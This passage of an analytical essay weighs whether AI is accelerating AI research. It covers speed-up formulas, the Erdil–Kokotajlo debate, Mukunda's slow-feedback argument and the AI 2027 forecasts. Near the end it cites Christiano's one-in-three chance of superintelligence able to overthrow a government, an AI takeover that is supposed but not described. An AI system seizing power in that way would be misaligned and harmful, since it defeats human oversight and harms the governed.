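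Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted some of the evidence from the public report. The formula gives a reason for caution, because a bottleneck in choosing research directions may be hard to see until AI has made most of the other work fast.

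### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the slow part of research still has to be done in full, but running many cheap experiments may substitute for choosing them well. Suppose an experiment chosen carefully by an expert has a 30% chance of success, while one chosen with little thought has a 5% chance. Running seven of the careless experiments gives about a 30% chance of at least one success. If experiments become more than seven times cheaper, a laboratory could do better by running more of them and spending less time choosing.

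Trial and error works only if someone can easily recognise a success and if experiments become cheaper. AI agents reduce the cost of writing code and monitoring a run, but they don't directly reduce the number of chips the run needs. Long training runs would therefore probably remain too expensive for this approach.

Choosing goals may also get faster or better. If AI speeds up the remaining share of the work by a factor of t, the formula becomes

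1 / ((1 − a)/t + a/s).

If AI does 80% of the work 50 times faster (a = 0.8, s = 50), the overall speed-up is 4.6. Doubling the speed of the remaining 20% raises it to 8.6, while making the AI's part another ten times faster raises it only to about 5. So once coding is already fast, a small improvement in research taste could matter more than a large improvement in coding.

### Erdil's doubts about a software-only loop

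Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He explained why in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel hosted the discussion on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

Erdil says they differ mainly over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI finds far more efficient ways to use them. That produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it runs out. About ten years of progress might happen in six months.

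Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop would run that far. He puts the chance of it happening within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole AI research process in 2027. After that, he expects models to quickly lose weaknesses such as needing large amounts of data.

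The mathematics results show that models can solve extremely hard problems, but they don't settle this dispute, because a proof needs no new data from the world and comparatively little hardware. Deciding between Erdil and Kokotajlo would require knowing how much better AI systems can get on the same chips, and whether each improvement makes the next one harder or easier to find.

### Mukunda's argument about fields with slow feedback

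In his Bloomberg column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda (2026) objects to extrapolating from mathematics to everything else. He observes that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all have plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. More intelligence might improve the choice of experiments, but it would not make the body respond sooner.

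His historical example is the aeroplane. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which gave them a quick way to find out what worked, as the engineers who stabilised the moon rocket's engine also had.

Mukunda also points out that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. About 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. This shows that the project needed much more than scientists, but cost shares don't measure how much sooner the bomb would have been ready if the physicists had worked faster.

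The argument about medicine is stronger, though it doesn't distinguish between how long each result takes and how many results there are. Suppose a treatment takes three years to design and seven to test. Designing it 50 times faster cuts the total from ten years to about seven, which is only 1.4 times faster overall. But if better judgement also raised the share of treatments that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many treatments, though each would still take about seven years.

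Mukunda and Patel could both be right on many points. Even if AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel predicts, an AI cancer researcher would still have to wait for its trials. They disagree more sharply about whether AI's gains will slow down. Mukunda argues that people use intelligence first where feedback is best, so it will be worth less on the problems that remain. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

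However, harder problems need not slow progress if the number of capable AI researchers grows fast enough. Mukunda himself cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, in which returns fall as software approaches its limits. Even so, in that model fully automated AI research would have a roughly 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one.

### Research taste in the AI 2027 forecasts

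*AI 2027*, an influential scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tries to describe this process month by month. In it, AI takes over coding, then the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

The team's later AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Automating coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of chips to run them on. After that, most further acceleration has to come from better research taste, which in this model includes learning more from each experiment.

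Suppose each doubling in software efficiency improves the AI's research taste, making each experiment 2^m times as valuable. The easy ideas also run out, so finding the next improvement at the same pace takes 2^β times as much research effort. If m is larger than β, progress speeds up further progress, and each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips or faster coding.

Small differences here have large effects. In the forecast behind the original scenario, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the central settings in the December 2025 model, better taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 3.2 years in the first case and 26 years in the second. The team was very unsure whether doublings would get faster or slower,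 and they got faster in 38% of its simulations.

The team had no direct measurements of how quickly AI's taste improves, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved from below average to the best human level on various other measures. This approach puts the transfer claim in numerical form by assuming that AI's judgment of what is worth trying improves about as fast as skills people already know how to score. The recent tests of research taste give this assumption only partial support, since models did well mainly where they had a score to guide them.

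People who replied to the model also questioned other assumptions. Companies might move chips from serving customers to research, which would allow more experiments. Human researchers might also develop better taste if AI lets them see the results of more experiments. Others argued that the space of possible ideas is so large that creative insight is an extremely valuable shortcut, and that without it AI would bring only a modest speed-up.

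The forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Then the METR report surprised them by pointing to faster progress than they had expected. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

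This progress has led forecasters to move their dates much earlier. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would do better using only AI researchers than using a team of the best human researchers without AI. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for this system was 2031, and by August he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

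One of their November methods kept only the simulations that matched the estimated speed-up of 1.7, and it gave a median date of February 2027. In the median simulation, AI matches a typical researcher's taste by September 2026. The team inferred this from the overall speed of progress without measuring taste, and the speed-up might have come from faster engineering instead. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation from how much staff say AI helps them gave mid-2028.

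### Predictions for the next two years

| Forecaster | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A leading model that can train its successor alone: 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | No such model by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years | AI keeps improving scores on research tasks, but the resulting models aren't much more capable in general |
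| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | Companies still depend on people to choose research directions at the end of 2027 |
| Erdil | A 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years | Progress accelerates through many orders of magnitude without many more chips |
| Mukunda | No dates, but smaller gains as AI moves to fields with slower feedback | Results improve as fast in those fields as they did in mathematics |

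Clark has said that if automation doesn't happen by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. This claim seems too strong, since his own forecast leaves a 40% chance that automation won't happen by then.

The same applies to Kokotajlo and Erdil. Suppose someone trusts them equally, and takes their estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 to be 50% and 20% respectively. That person should trust Erdil more if it doesn't happen, but only by 62% to 38%, and Kokotajlo more if it does, by 71% to 29%.

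Erdil has also made more ordinary predictions. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects much more, so failure on these tasks would count against both, and more heavily against Kokotajlo.

Many people have views in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, is more cautious. He remembers that the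 main dangers debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule, and he thinks the culture of the leading laboratories amplifies alarm.

The most useful evidence may come from repeating METR's measurement. If AI leads 80% of a laboratory's research in a year but progress is still only about twice its old rate, something AI can't yet provide is probably holding the work back. Research taste and a shortage of chips would be two of the main possibilities. If progress instead reaches five or ten times its old rate without a matching increase in chips, it would be hard to argue that human judgement about goals is a serious bottleneck in AI research. Mukunda's claims will take longer to test, because a cancer trial that starts in 2027 may not have results until the 2030s.
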